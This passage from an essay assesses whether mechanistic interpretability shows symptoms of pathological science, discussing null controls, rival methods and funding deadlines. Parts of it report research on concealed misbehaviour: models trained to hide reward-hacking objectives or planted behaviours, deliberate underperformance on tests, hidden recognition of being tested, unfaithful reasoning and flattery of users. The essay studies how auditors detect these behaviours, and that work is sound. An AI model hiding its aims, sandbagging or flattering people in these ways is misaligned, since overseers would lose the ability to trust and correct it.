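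| New SAE variants, 2024–2026 | Silent latents, overactive latents, absorption | Better SAEs are more useful | Not clearly | Ad hoc for now: new content, none confirmed |
| SAEs are for discovery, 2025 | Linear probes and prompting did better | SAEs beat other ways of exploring | Mixed | Ad hoc for now; no new content if it only excuses failures |
| Better labels for steering, 2026 | SAEs lost on *AxBench* | The same SAEs steer better | Yes, but prompting is still better | Not ad hoc |
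| Transcoders and attribution graphs, 2024–2025 | SAEs do not describe computation | Changing a feature alters the output as the graph implies | Yes, by the same team | Not ad hoc |
| Parameter decomposition, 2025–2026 | Feature splitting | Weights divide into a limited number of understandable mechanisms | Works on language models; little that is new so far | Ad hoc for now: new content, not yet confirmed |
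| Training networks to have sparse circuits, 2025 | Circuits too large to understand | Small circuits are enough to explain a behaviour | Yes, by the same team, in newly trained models | Not ad hoc |
| Pragmatic interpretability, 2025 | Slow progress towards full understanding | None about how networks work | Not applicable | A change of aim |

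## Going through Langmuir's six symptoms

Sorting a programme's responses to failure requires years of published results. An outsider can sometimes check for Langmuir's symptoms much faster, as happened with N-rays.

### Wood and the missing prism

In 1903 René Blondlot, a distinguished physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after the city. He reported that living and inanimate things both gave them off, that they passed through aluminium but not lead, and that an aluminium prism bent them as a glass prism bends light. According to Bauer, scores of French scientists studied N-rays and published hundreds of papers, while scientists in other countries could not reproduce them.

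The rays supposedly made faint spots of light, and the experimenters read their positions off a scale by eye in a dark room. The American physicist Robert Wood came to watch and secretly removed the prism. With nothing to bend the rays, the spots should have moved or vanished, but the observer went on reading out the same positions. Wood published his account in *Nature* in 1904 and convinced almost everyone, though not Blondlot.

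Blondlot had reason to trust his method of judging the brightness of sparks by eye, because he had used it to measure the speed of X-rays and colleagues had praised that work. He still went wrong when he applied it to something new.

Interpretability researchers can copy Wood's trick by running a null control, the same analysis applied where there is nothing to find. The usual choice is an untrained network with random weights. If a method explains that network as convincingly as it explains a trained one, the explanation can't be evidence of what the trained network learned.

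### Null controls on heat maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran such controls on saliency maps, the heat maps of input attribution, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which Leavitt and Morcos cited. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones block by block, starting from the output end, and redrew the maps at each stage. In a second experiment they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. That network could not have learned any real connection between images and labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images.

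The simplest pixel-by-pixel heat map and a method called GradCAM both changed in both experiments, as they should. But a popular variant called Guided BackProp produced the same map however much of the network the researchers randomized. Two other methods gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the scores no longer matched the originals on which pixels counted for the answer and which against it, a change that anyone judging by eye would have missed.

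*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result depends on the task as well as the method. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a sound method and a useless one may both highlight the object. The researchers therefore combined several objects in one image and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided BackProp then highlighted the relevant object, and its maps looked different from a random network's. So a method can fail a null control because the test images were too easy. The researchers also pointed out that nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

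### Null controls on sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it stood before its first training step;
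- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same average and spread;
- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers;
- the trained model reading fresh random noise in place of every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE, then had to use the explanation to tell which marked tokens really activated the latent. Scores were similar for the trained and random models, especially the larger ones, and close to chance for the model that read noise. The scoring procedure can therefore give low scores, but it doesn't reliably give them to random networks.

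The control also shows that a random network still carries information about its input, unlike Wood's apparatus with the prism removed. The word "deadline" is always converted to the same numbers at the input, and random layers preserve much of that regularity, so an SAE can find a latent that really does respond to "deadline". Heap and colleagues speculate that text already has the overlapping structure that SAEs are designed to find, and that random networks preserve or even amplify it.

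They also found a difference that the usual scores don't capture. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected of more abstract features. In random models, latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. Each latent has a trigger, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when active. One baseline froze every direction at its random starting value, and another froze every trigger. A third let each direction move at most about 37 degrees from its starting value.

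This last baseline nearly matched fully trained SAEs, which was the headline result. It scored 0.87 to their 0.90 on how well a language model's label predicted a latent's activity, and 0.73 to their 0.72 on editing one fact about a city, such as its country, without disturbing others, such as its language.

However, the baseline is less random than it sounds. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. In the team's main model, which has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. A direction allowed to turn by 37 degrees can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature it needs to match, so this baseline can learn a good deal.

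The stricter baselines did worse. An SAE with frozen directions reproduced 58 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for a trained one, and scored about 0.6 on editing facts. But both scored 0.70 on a test that uses the single latent that best matches a concept. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov's team presents these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, which is fair, since training clearly achieves something that only some of the tests detect.

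### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, takes its title from a dead salmon in which brain-imaging researchers once found apparent activity. Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on the language model BERT after randomising all its weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found activations that tracked whether a review was positive. A probe also did better than guessing. The usual correction for multiple comparisons would remove the individual correlations, but it doesn't help when a result is well above chance but typical of a random network.

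For those cases they propose a test. A researcher runs the analysis on the trained network, then repeats it on a number of randomised copies and counts how many copies score at least as well:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (number of random copies + 1)

Suppose a probe on the trained network is right 80 per cent of the time, and probes on 3 of 20 random copies match it. Then p is 4 ÷ 21, or 0.19, and the researcher has no good evidence that training mattered.

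Méloux and colleagues tried this on three published kinds of finding, with 20 random copies each time:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. The gap did tend to widen in the later layers.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat the simple baseline.
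- **Places on a map in a Pythia model.** The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, which already held some geographical information, but by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead.

The test has eliminated one finding, trimmed another and confirmed a third, so it can distinguish between findings. But twenty random copies are very few. Even if the trained network beats all of them, p is 1 ÷ 21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A researcher who corrected for testing all twelve of BERT's layers would need at least 239 random copies for any layer to pass. The negative result on sentiment could therefore mean either that the feature is absent or that the test was too weak to detect it.

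### The symptoms in measurable form

With null controls, an appraiser can measure most of Langmuir's symptoms. The versions for interpretability below are new, since Langmuir had physics and chemistry in mind.

| Langmuir's symptom | What to measure in interpretability | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| The effect does not grow with its cause | The outcome at several strengths of an intervention | The same outcome at every strength |
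| The effect is barely detectable | The gap between a trained network and a null control | A large gap over guessing but a small one over the control |
| Claims of great accuracy | Whether the precise number measures what the claim is about | A high score for something else |
| Fantastic theories | Conflict with well-established facts | No good measure exists |
| Excuses thought up on the spot | Whether each reply has a new consequence that someone confirmed | Replies with none |
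| Supporters rise to about half, then dwindle | Replication by independent teams | Only the original team gets the result |

### Does the effect grow with its cause?

Guided BackProp is the clearest match to this symptom in the field. Its heat maps are supposed to depend on what the network has learned, but they stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues destroyed that learning step by step.

Circuits research has done better, as the gradual removal of symbolic induction heads showed. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) compares removing its chosen components with removing ten random sets of the same size, and calls this "recommended and common practice".

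A flat response still doesn't prove an illusion, because other parts of a network may compensate for a removed component, as with the redundant induction heads. Some theories also predict a response that isn't gradual, such as ignition in global workspace theory. The appraiser should therefore count a flat response against a theory only if the theory predicted a gradual one before anyone ran the experiment.

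### Large compared with what?

Interpretability effects are rarely near the limit of detection in Langmuir's sense, because researchers can test as many inputs as they like. But the effects can shrink a great deal when the baseline is a random network instead of guessing, as they did for the sentiment probes. For SAE explanations in large Pythia models, the gap between trained and random networks nearly disappeared. This symptom fits interpretability best, and it applies to some of the field's most widely used scores.

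Other methods pass. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a network's raw dimensions without training an extra tool such as an SAE. Its detection scores were between 0.76 and 0.84 on three language models and between 0.60 and 0.68 on untrained copies, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The researchers looked for 175 features in each untrained model. None reached their threshold of 0.75 in two of the models, and 11 did in the third. An open-ended search of the untrained models found one candidate, which grouped "widely" with "itched" and "EqualTo". The researchers used only one untrained copy of each model, so they can't say how much the scores vary between copies, but the gap between trained and untrained models is wide and similar in all three.

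### Precise about the wrong thing

Blondlot's team read consistent numbers off a scale, but the numbers had nothing to do with N-rays. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* contains a modern equivalent. Korznikov's team invented 3,200 features, mixed them into activations with 100 dimensions, and trained four kinds of SAE on the result. Because they had made the features, they could count how many each SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Yet three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

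The researchers argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, but that isn't obvious. Random directions overlap about five times as much in the test's 100 dimensions as in a real model's 2,304, which makes the test's features harder to tell apart. However, the fourth SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally common, so the task was not impossible.

An appraiser should therefore read a reconstruction score as a measure of how well an SAE copies activations, and ask for separate evidence that its latents are the network's features. Claims of great accuracy appear more in the field's metrics than in what its researchers say. Leo Gao, for example, has said that every method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

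### Theories, excuses and supporters

Langmuir's complaint about fantastic theories is hard to apply to interpretability, and an appraiser gains little by asking whether an idea seems strange. Cold fusion conflicted with decades of neutron measurements, but nobody has comparable experience of what goes on inside a language model. Superposition seems odd, but its geometry is sound. The claim that a chatbot has a global workspace may seem fantastic to many people, yet it led to experiments that could have failed.

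The record on excuses is mixed. Among the responses to failure classified earlier, some revisions led to confirmed claims and others are ad hoc for now. Rousseau thought the most important symptom was avoiding the experiment that could settle the matter. In interpretability, null controls are such an experiment, and researchers have run them on their own methods several times and published the embarrassing results. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, recommends comparing trained models with their random starting points as a simple routine check, and cites heat maps and SAEs as methods that such comparisons have called into question.

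Nobody has counted interpretability's supporters over time in a way that would test Langmuir's curve. Replication is easier to check, and results that weaken the field's claims have been easier to repeat than results that support them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model, with its weights randomised, and again found that explanations of the SAEs' latents could score highly. But those latents did not recur across SAEs trained from different random starts. The paper suggests recurrence as an extra check on whether a latent reflects anything in the model. A method can produce the same error each time, though, as the polywater recipe did, so a latent that recurs may still be an artefact that every such SAE produces.

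The field clearly shows one of Langmuir's symptoms, effects that shrink when researchers make the right comparison, and partly shows another, misplaced precision. There has been little independent replication. Guided BackProp showed a third symptom, an effect that barely changes when its cause does, but it belongs to input attribution, a rival to the mechanistic programme.

### Bauer's objection

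Bauer thinks scientists should abandon the phrase "pathological science" because Langmuir's symptoms also turn up in sound research. The writer Richard Rhodes has pointed out that Langmuir's list closely fits the discovery of prions, the proteins behind mad cow disease, for which Stanley Prusiner won a Nobel Prize. Particle physicists need computers to separate their signals from background noise. Scientists claim that atomic clocks are accurate to ten decimal places or more. Cosmologists discuss black holes and eleven dimensions. Bauer adds that scientists routinely revise their assumptions to protect a core belief, as Lakatos observed.

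Langmuir's symptom of support that rises and then falls doesn't fit parapsychology or water dowsing, where belief has lasted for decades without fading. Bauer suspects that good fields, such as high-temperature superconductivity, also boom and then shrink. He notes that nobody has data on how research normally grows, so nobody can say what abnormal growth looks like.

He also thinks the word "pathological" implies misconduct. In his view, Blondlot behaved as any good physicist would have, and if anyone acted unethically it was Wood, who interfered with an experiment to deceive his hosts. This objection doesn't apply to Langmuir, who had honest people in mind.

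Bauer is right that nobody can classify a field by counting symptoms. Each symptom is best used as a reason to ask for a particular control. Particle physicists work close to the limit of detection, but like LIGO's team, they can say how often background noise alone would produce their signal. Blondlot also worked close to the limit of detection, but he could not have said how often his observers would see spots with no rays present. Bauer's own account of N-rays supports this use of the symptoms, because he finds nothing wrong with Blondlot's conduct and still describes one simple test that settled the question.

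His point about Lakatos has a similar answer, because Langmuir was complaining only about the revisions that Lakatos called ad hoc. The reply does mean giving up part of Langmuir's list. The sixth symptom has no control to go with it, so an appraiser should drop the curve of supporters and keep only the question about replication.

### A real effect with the wrong explanation

Passing a null control shows that an effect exists, but not that the researcher's explanation of it is right. Polywater's odd properties were real, but impurities caused them.

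*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (October 2026) demonstrates the difference on its own result. It tests whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a finished model further on example answers, leaves a detectable mark on the model's activations. Using an SAE, the researchers found a difference about 16 standard deviations beyond what they saw between repeated training runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation. They then replaced the SAE with 32,768 random directions, adjusted so that about as many were active at a time, and repeated the whole analysis. The mark was just as clear, at about 17 standard deviations on a slightly different measure.

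The fine-tuning signature is therefore real, but detecting it isn't evidence of anything special about SAE features, and the researchers decline to call it an SAE signature. The control also means anyone can now run the test without training an SAE. The researchers add that they tried only one set of random directions, so they can't promise that every set would work.

Méloux and colleagues describe a deeper version of the problem. Suppose a network has two parallel pathways, A and B, and either is enough to produce the right answer. One researcher finds the circuit through A, and another finds the circuit through B. Each can show that her circuit works on its own and that no random network contains a similar one. Both circuits pass every control, so each researcher may believe that hers is the explanation. Exhaustive searches of very small networks have found many incompatible explanations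 of the same behaviour, as two teams did by hand with the networks that learned group operations.

Random networks can't settle such a dispute, because both accounts do better than them. An experiment has to test something on which the two accounts disagree, for instance by disabling A and checking whether the model still gives the same answer. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* recommends this sort of evidence, saying that explanations should predict when a model will cope with unfamiliar inputs, when it will fail, and which interventions would change that.

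## Comparing interpretability with its rivals and deciding how long to wait

Null controls can show a researcher that an effect is real. Whether she should keep working on it is a separate question, and for Lakatos the answer depends on the competition. Every programme has failures, and it loses only when a rival accounts for its successes and predicts new facts besides. Mechanistic interpretability has at least three rivals:

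- **Behavioural testing.** Researchers vary a model's inputs and study its outputs without looking inside.
- **Reading the model's written reasoning.** Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another AI system checks those steps.
- **Representation engineering.** This is the "top-down" approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that go with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them, without tracing circuits.

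These approaches don't all have the same goal. Behavioural testing doesn't explain how the Othello network stores its board, so it can't replace mechanistic interpretability as a source of explanations. It can still be better at practical tasks, such as finding out whether a chatbot has a hidden aim, and most direct comparisons have been on tasks of that kind.

### Looking for planted problems

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the results of an auditing game. They had trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. Amodei reported in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that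 some of the winning teams had used interpretability tools productively. But the game can't show how much the tools mattered, because every team with the weights also had the training data.

People can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the test. They made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They also trained each version not to admit its behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

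The best tools were "scaffolded", meaning that a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

| What the agent had | How the tool works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The model continues passages of plain text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The model writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The helper supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
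| Honesty steering | Researchers add a direction for honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

Sheshadri's team tried five tools that read or change activations, including SAEs and two kinds of steering. On the model versions that were easiest to audit, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On versions with stronger training against admitting the behaviour, the agent did nearly 4 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. SAEs helped little overall, but for one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 8 runs out of 16 with an SAE, compared with 1 by chatting. It succeeded in 15 with either scaffolded text completion or scaffolded prefilling.

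Representation engineering did not clearly do better. Honesty steering, one such method, made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. A second kind of steering, based on a direction associated with confessions, was among the best of the five.

Some details of the design probably hurt the interpretability tools. Most of them read activations from 50 generic prompts, whereas the helper model could aim its prompts at the agent's suspicions. The agent was also a small model and sometimes missed a good clue. When the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, an SAE showed it features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but it asked general questions about puzzles. However, most of the researchers had ties to Anthropic, which has invested heavily in interpretability, so they had little reason to bias the test against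 it.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Testing interpretability on planted problems may make it look better than it is. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, point out that narrow training often leaves an obvious trace, a concept that is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can succeed by flagging that concept. The paper therefore tests interpretability tools on mistakes and quirks that arise naturally.

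In one example, a Google model called Gemma had to explain a short computer script. The script called randomNum(10, 2), which returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. An AI investigator suspected that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled Gemma. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

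The researchers ran thousands of such investigations and turned the results into a quiz. A second AI system read the original conversation and a claim, for example that renaming the inputs would change the answer, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by 15 or less. In some runs the quiz-taker could also consult one of three tools:

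- SAEs;
- activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations;
- natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a description in English.

None of the tools improved the results on either of two models, with quiz-takers from any of three companies. Letting another AI system adjust the prompts and settings overnight did not help either. The tools changed the quiz-taker's answers, but misled the quiz-taker about as much as they helped. The natural language autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but included the causal link between them for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims.

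The quiz did not allow anyone to edit activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result the quiz-taker had to predict. The rule is reasonable, but it excludes the swaps and removals behind most of the mechanistic programme's confirmed predictions. The quiz result counts against reading activations to explain behaviour whose cause is already in the prompt, but it gives little evidence about circuits.

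Defenders can reply that these tools are better for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them, as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues for SAEs. Karvonen's team checked four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested an explanation. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated prompts in its training data into English but left the answers in Russian. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases is a small sample, and a good guess is easier to recognise once somebody has confirmed it, but the tools' advantage as a source of ideas remains unproven.

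Reading a model's written reasoning is not a safe alternative either. To test it, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If removing the hint changes the answer, the reasoning should have mentioned the hint, but it often doesn't. Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning in behaviour that nobody had set up, and many cases in which the cause was not easy to predict from the written reasoning. Their interpretability tools did no better on a model that reasons in writing.

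### Where behaviour can't settle the question

Interpretability has a stronger claim where the model's behaviour may be misleading. Amodei says that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment, led by Jordan Taylor, in which auditors who could only talk to the models could not identify those that deliberately did badly in tests of their abilities. Interpretability might have succeeded there, but the experiment doesn't show that it would have.

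Developers have started to apply interpretability tools to questions that have no known answer and to report the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Karvonen's team, Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use these tools to investigate questions such as whether the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Anthropic warns readers about how far to trust most of these findings.

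The most useful contribution of this kind is still the Sonnet 4.5 result, in which subtracting a direction associated with being tested exposed misbehaviour that the usual tests had missed. The researchers needed only that one direction, so representation engineering deserves more of the credit.

The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives a more recent example. It reports that natural language autoencoders showed Claude registering a test on 26 per cent of the problems in one set of coding tasks, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. The real conversations serve as a partial null control, since a tool that found signs of a test everywhere would have flagged them too. But coding tasks differ from ordinary conversations in many other ways, some of which may have triggered the tool.

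### Hendrycks and Hiscott against Potts

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the evidence is already strong enough to justify cutting the field's funding. They argue that researchers should start with the large-scale patterns of a complex system such as a large model, just as meteorologists study the weather without tracking individual molecules. They add that a modern model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could describe the model, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller one. Any summary must also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

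*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers from late 2023, gives rough numbers for this last point. Researchers can replace part of a model with their explanation of it and measure how much of the performance survives. One participant estimated that an explanation covering less than about 98 per cent of GPT-4's advantage over a crude word-frequency predictor would describe a system no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The missing 2 per cent could contain everything new about GPT-4, including any new danger. Another participant replied that the improvements probably lie in a few crucial places, so explaining those might be enough, but conceded that a requirement of 99 per cent would be very discouraging. One of the best explanations the participants could name covered a single attention head in a small model, and it recovered 77 per cent, or 30 to 40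 per cent on a stricter version of the test.

Hendrycks and Hiscott then list methods that have disappointed. Besides heat maps and SAEs, they mention a neuron in BERT that seemed to have a clear role until researchers tried different sentences, and a DeepMind team that worked for months on one task in a model with 70 billion weights. The components the team found did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend that planners assume mechanistic interpretability will fail.

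These cases count against the mechanistic programme, except for the heat maps, which belong to a rival. Hendrycks helped to develop the alternative he prefers, so it also deserves scrutiny. Like the mechanistic programme, it usually assumes that concepts are directions in the activations, so its successes count more against the programme's claims about circuits than against those about features.

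Potts answers the argument from complexity by saying that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without despairing. Amodei's essay repeats Chris Olah's less reassuring comparison, that engineers grow these systems more than they build them. Potts still has a point, because an interpretability researcher can read every weight in a network and repeat an experiment exactly. He also credits the field with practical improvements, saying that the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of another kind of language model.

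Potts's most quoted kind of argument is historical. People once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and number theory seemed useless until modern encryption. These cases are a good reason not to reject a field because it is unfashionable, but Potts lists only fields that succeeded. Scientists also dismissed polywater and cold fusion, and so far they have been right. His advice to judge a field claim by claim is more useful.

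Potts concedes a lot on safety. In 2025 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively. People noticed this from its behaviour, and engineers fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature. Potts wrote that he had no success story, although the Sonnet 4.5 result, published the following month, comes close. If he were responsible for a model's safety, he would rely on large-scale behavioural testing for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working.

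Hendrycks and Hiscott would presumably agree with Potts about the present. The two sides disagree about what researchers will need once models are so good at passing tests that their behaviour proves little. Potts expects analysis of models' activations to help then, while Hendrycks and Hiscott expect representation engineering to be enough. AuditBench and the system cards don't settle this, because nobody can yet study such a model in a case where the right answer is already known.

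### Feyerabend's dilemma

Mechanistic interpretability may still be worth continuing even if its rivals are ahead on some jobs. If a funder in 1975 had closed every programme that had not yet detected what it was looking for, the search for gravitational waves would have ended forty years before LIGO's first signal.

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, used cases like this to pose a dilemma for him. If Lakatos's test requires scientists to abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered. Lakatos would then be condemning good science, as he had accused Popper of doing. If the test requires nothing of them, Feyerabend thought, it hardly differs from "anything goes".

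Lakatos replied that a philosopher can say a programme is degenerating, but should not tell scientists to leave it or funders to stop paying for it. The programme's members only have to admit its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this position to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest anyone.

Feyerabend suggested that Lakatos would have answered him if Lakatos had lived, but Lakatos had years to reply. According to the encyclopedia, his surviving letters contain no answer, only joking threats to take Feyerabend to pieces. Alan Musgrave, who co-wrote the entry, tried to construct an answer on Lakatos's behalf in 1976, but the entry still lists the problem as open.

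The dilemma is less severe if a verdict can have different consequences for different people. A scientist who stays with a struggling programme risks mainly her own time. A programme can still recover if one funder halves its budget, but not if that funder persuades all the others to close it. Urbach's mistaken verdict on IQ research would have done little harm if its only effect had been to shift some funding. This doesn't settle how much a funder should cut or when, so Feyerabend could still ask, "why not wait a bit longer?"

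### Is interpretability merely stuck?

One good reason to wait is that a programme can't yet be tested. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, thinks such programmes need a third category, "stagnant", alongside Lakatos's "progressive" and "degenerating", because no evidence is coming in that could show which of those two they are. Branahl sets four conditions for stagnation and applies them to quantum gravity, the attempt to unite general relativity with quantum theory. The entries for interpretability are new.

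| Condition for stagnation | Quantum gravity | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers no longer think occasional confirmation describes their field | Met; no experiment has confirmed any of the theories | Not met; confirmations are few but continue |
| No rival is making progress | Roughly met; the main theories face the same obstacle | Not met; behavioural testing and representation engineering are active rivals |
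| An outside obstacle prevents tests | Met; the necessary energies are far beyond any accelerator | Not met; researchers can test open models now |
| The subject is too important to abandon | Met | Probably met |

The condition about rivals matters because a rival's progress shows that progress is possible. Branahl would call a programme degenerating if it made no progress while a rival did.

The mechanistic programme's hard core includes the claim that people can understand the features and circuits. If the limits of the human mind prevent this, the programme's central claim is false, so those limits aren't an outside obstacle and waiting won't help. Branahl allows for limits of this kind, although he calls them speculative.

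Branahl thinks researchers in a stagnant programme can reasonably carry on, while funders might delay the largest expenses, such as a particle accelerator costing about 20 billion dollars, until there are signs of progress. Interpretability researchers can't justify patience on these grounds, because one of Karvonen's investigations costs a dollar or two. The field's successes and failures therefore already count as evidence for or against it.

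### Checking the forecasts

Dated forecasts about the field can also help someone decide how long to wait. On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on SAEs, each with a probability, and he later scored them in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024). He gave a 99 per cent chance that the latents would make sense to people who looked at them, 95 per cent that turning selected latents up or down would change the model's behaviour, and 80 per cent that the paper would include a hand-picked demonstration of some useful kind of task.

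The other seven would have shown that SAEs were useful in practice, and he gave each of them a probability of 25 per cent or less. They included finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as rival methods, and repairing a fault that was absent from the SAE's training data. When the paper appeared later that month, it contained the three he expected and, in his judgement, none of the other seven.

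Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p for each thing it didn't, where p was his probability that it would do that thing. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 and the seven absences subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. He had expected 3.74 of the ten and got 3. He wrote that the paper had underperformed his expectations, and he worried that Anthropic's work served its image more than safety. But if the seven were independent, his probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that none would happen, so a score of −0.74 is unremarkable. A commenter on his post objected that only a company like Anthropic could show that SAEs work on such large models, while outsiders could run the other experiments.

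The longer-term check is more informative. In *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, traders on the forecasting site Manifold bet on whether anyone would achieve eight of the ten on a comparably capable model by 26 May 2025. The answer was no, but the person who ran the question presumed this and waited briefly for objections, so it is weak evidence about exactly how many were achieved. The result still fits Casper's distinction between showing that a method does something and showing that it beats the alternatives, which he drew ten months before DeepMind published its disappointing results.

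The deadline for Amodei's forecast of an "MRI for AI" is between 2030 and 2035. His essay also gives a nearer goal for Anthropic, which is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. It will be hard to judge whether Anthropic has met this goal, because Amodei doesn't list the problems, define "reliably", or specify whether "by 2027" means the beginning or the end of that year.

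The goal looks some way off on the public evidence of October 2026, including AuditBench and Karvonen's quiz, though Anthropic may have better unpublished methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a hospital MRI scanner detects blood flow and can't trace thoughts neuron by neuron, so a true "MRI for AI" might be a success for their approach.

### Setting a deadline

A funder can answer Feyerabend's question by deciding in advance how much a disappointing year should count against the programme. Suppose she gives it a 50 per cent chance of being sound, meaning that it can eventually beat its strongest rival at a job that matters. She thinks a sound programme would have a 15 per cent chance of a clear win each year, or about an 80 per cent chance of at least one in ten years, and that an unsound one would never win. Each year without a win multiplies the odds that the programme is sound by 0.85.

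| Years without a clear win | Probability that the programme is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 7 | 24% |
| 10 | 16% |

If she has decided to cut her support when the probability falls below 25 per cent, she will do so after the seventh year. The numbers are invented, and somebody more optimistic would choose others. But once she has written them down, she can't keep granting one more year. The cut should not be a ban, because the programme would still have a 24 per cent chance of being sound.

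A deadline is only as good as the test that goes with it. Someone who wants to set one should write down:

1. **The job.** Someone outside the programme should choose it, and it should be one for which interpretability claims an advantage, such as detecting concealed problems.
2. **The rival.** The comparison should use the strongest alternative on the day of the test. A method that beats the behavioural tools of 2026 in 2030 may still be behind.
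3. **The margin and the number of cases.** If the rival succeeds half the time, detecting an improvement to 70 per cent takes about 90 separate problems for each side. Giving both sides the same problems usually reduces the number. AuditBench has only 14 different behaviours, however often the agent repeats its audits.
4. **The date and the consequence.** For example, the funder might halve the budget at the end of 2030 and restore it if an independent team later reports a win.

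Different people will need different rules for deciding how long to wait. Researchers can reasonably stay with a programme whose odds are poor if they publish its failures. The participants in the 2023 dialogue suggest that researchers have either a task on which their method measurably improves or a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful. Without either, a project's members have no way to notice that it has failed.

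Funders can support work that isn't yet competitive. One participant in the dialogue calls this "industrial policy", after the way governments subsidise young industries, and adds that the final comparison still matters. The deadline keeps the subsidy from becoming permanent. Funders also have reason to fund several programmes at once, because a verdict reached now may, in thirteen years, look as mistaken as Urbach's.

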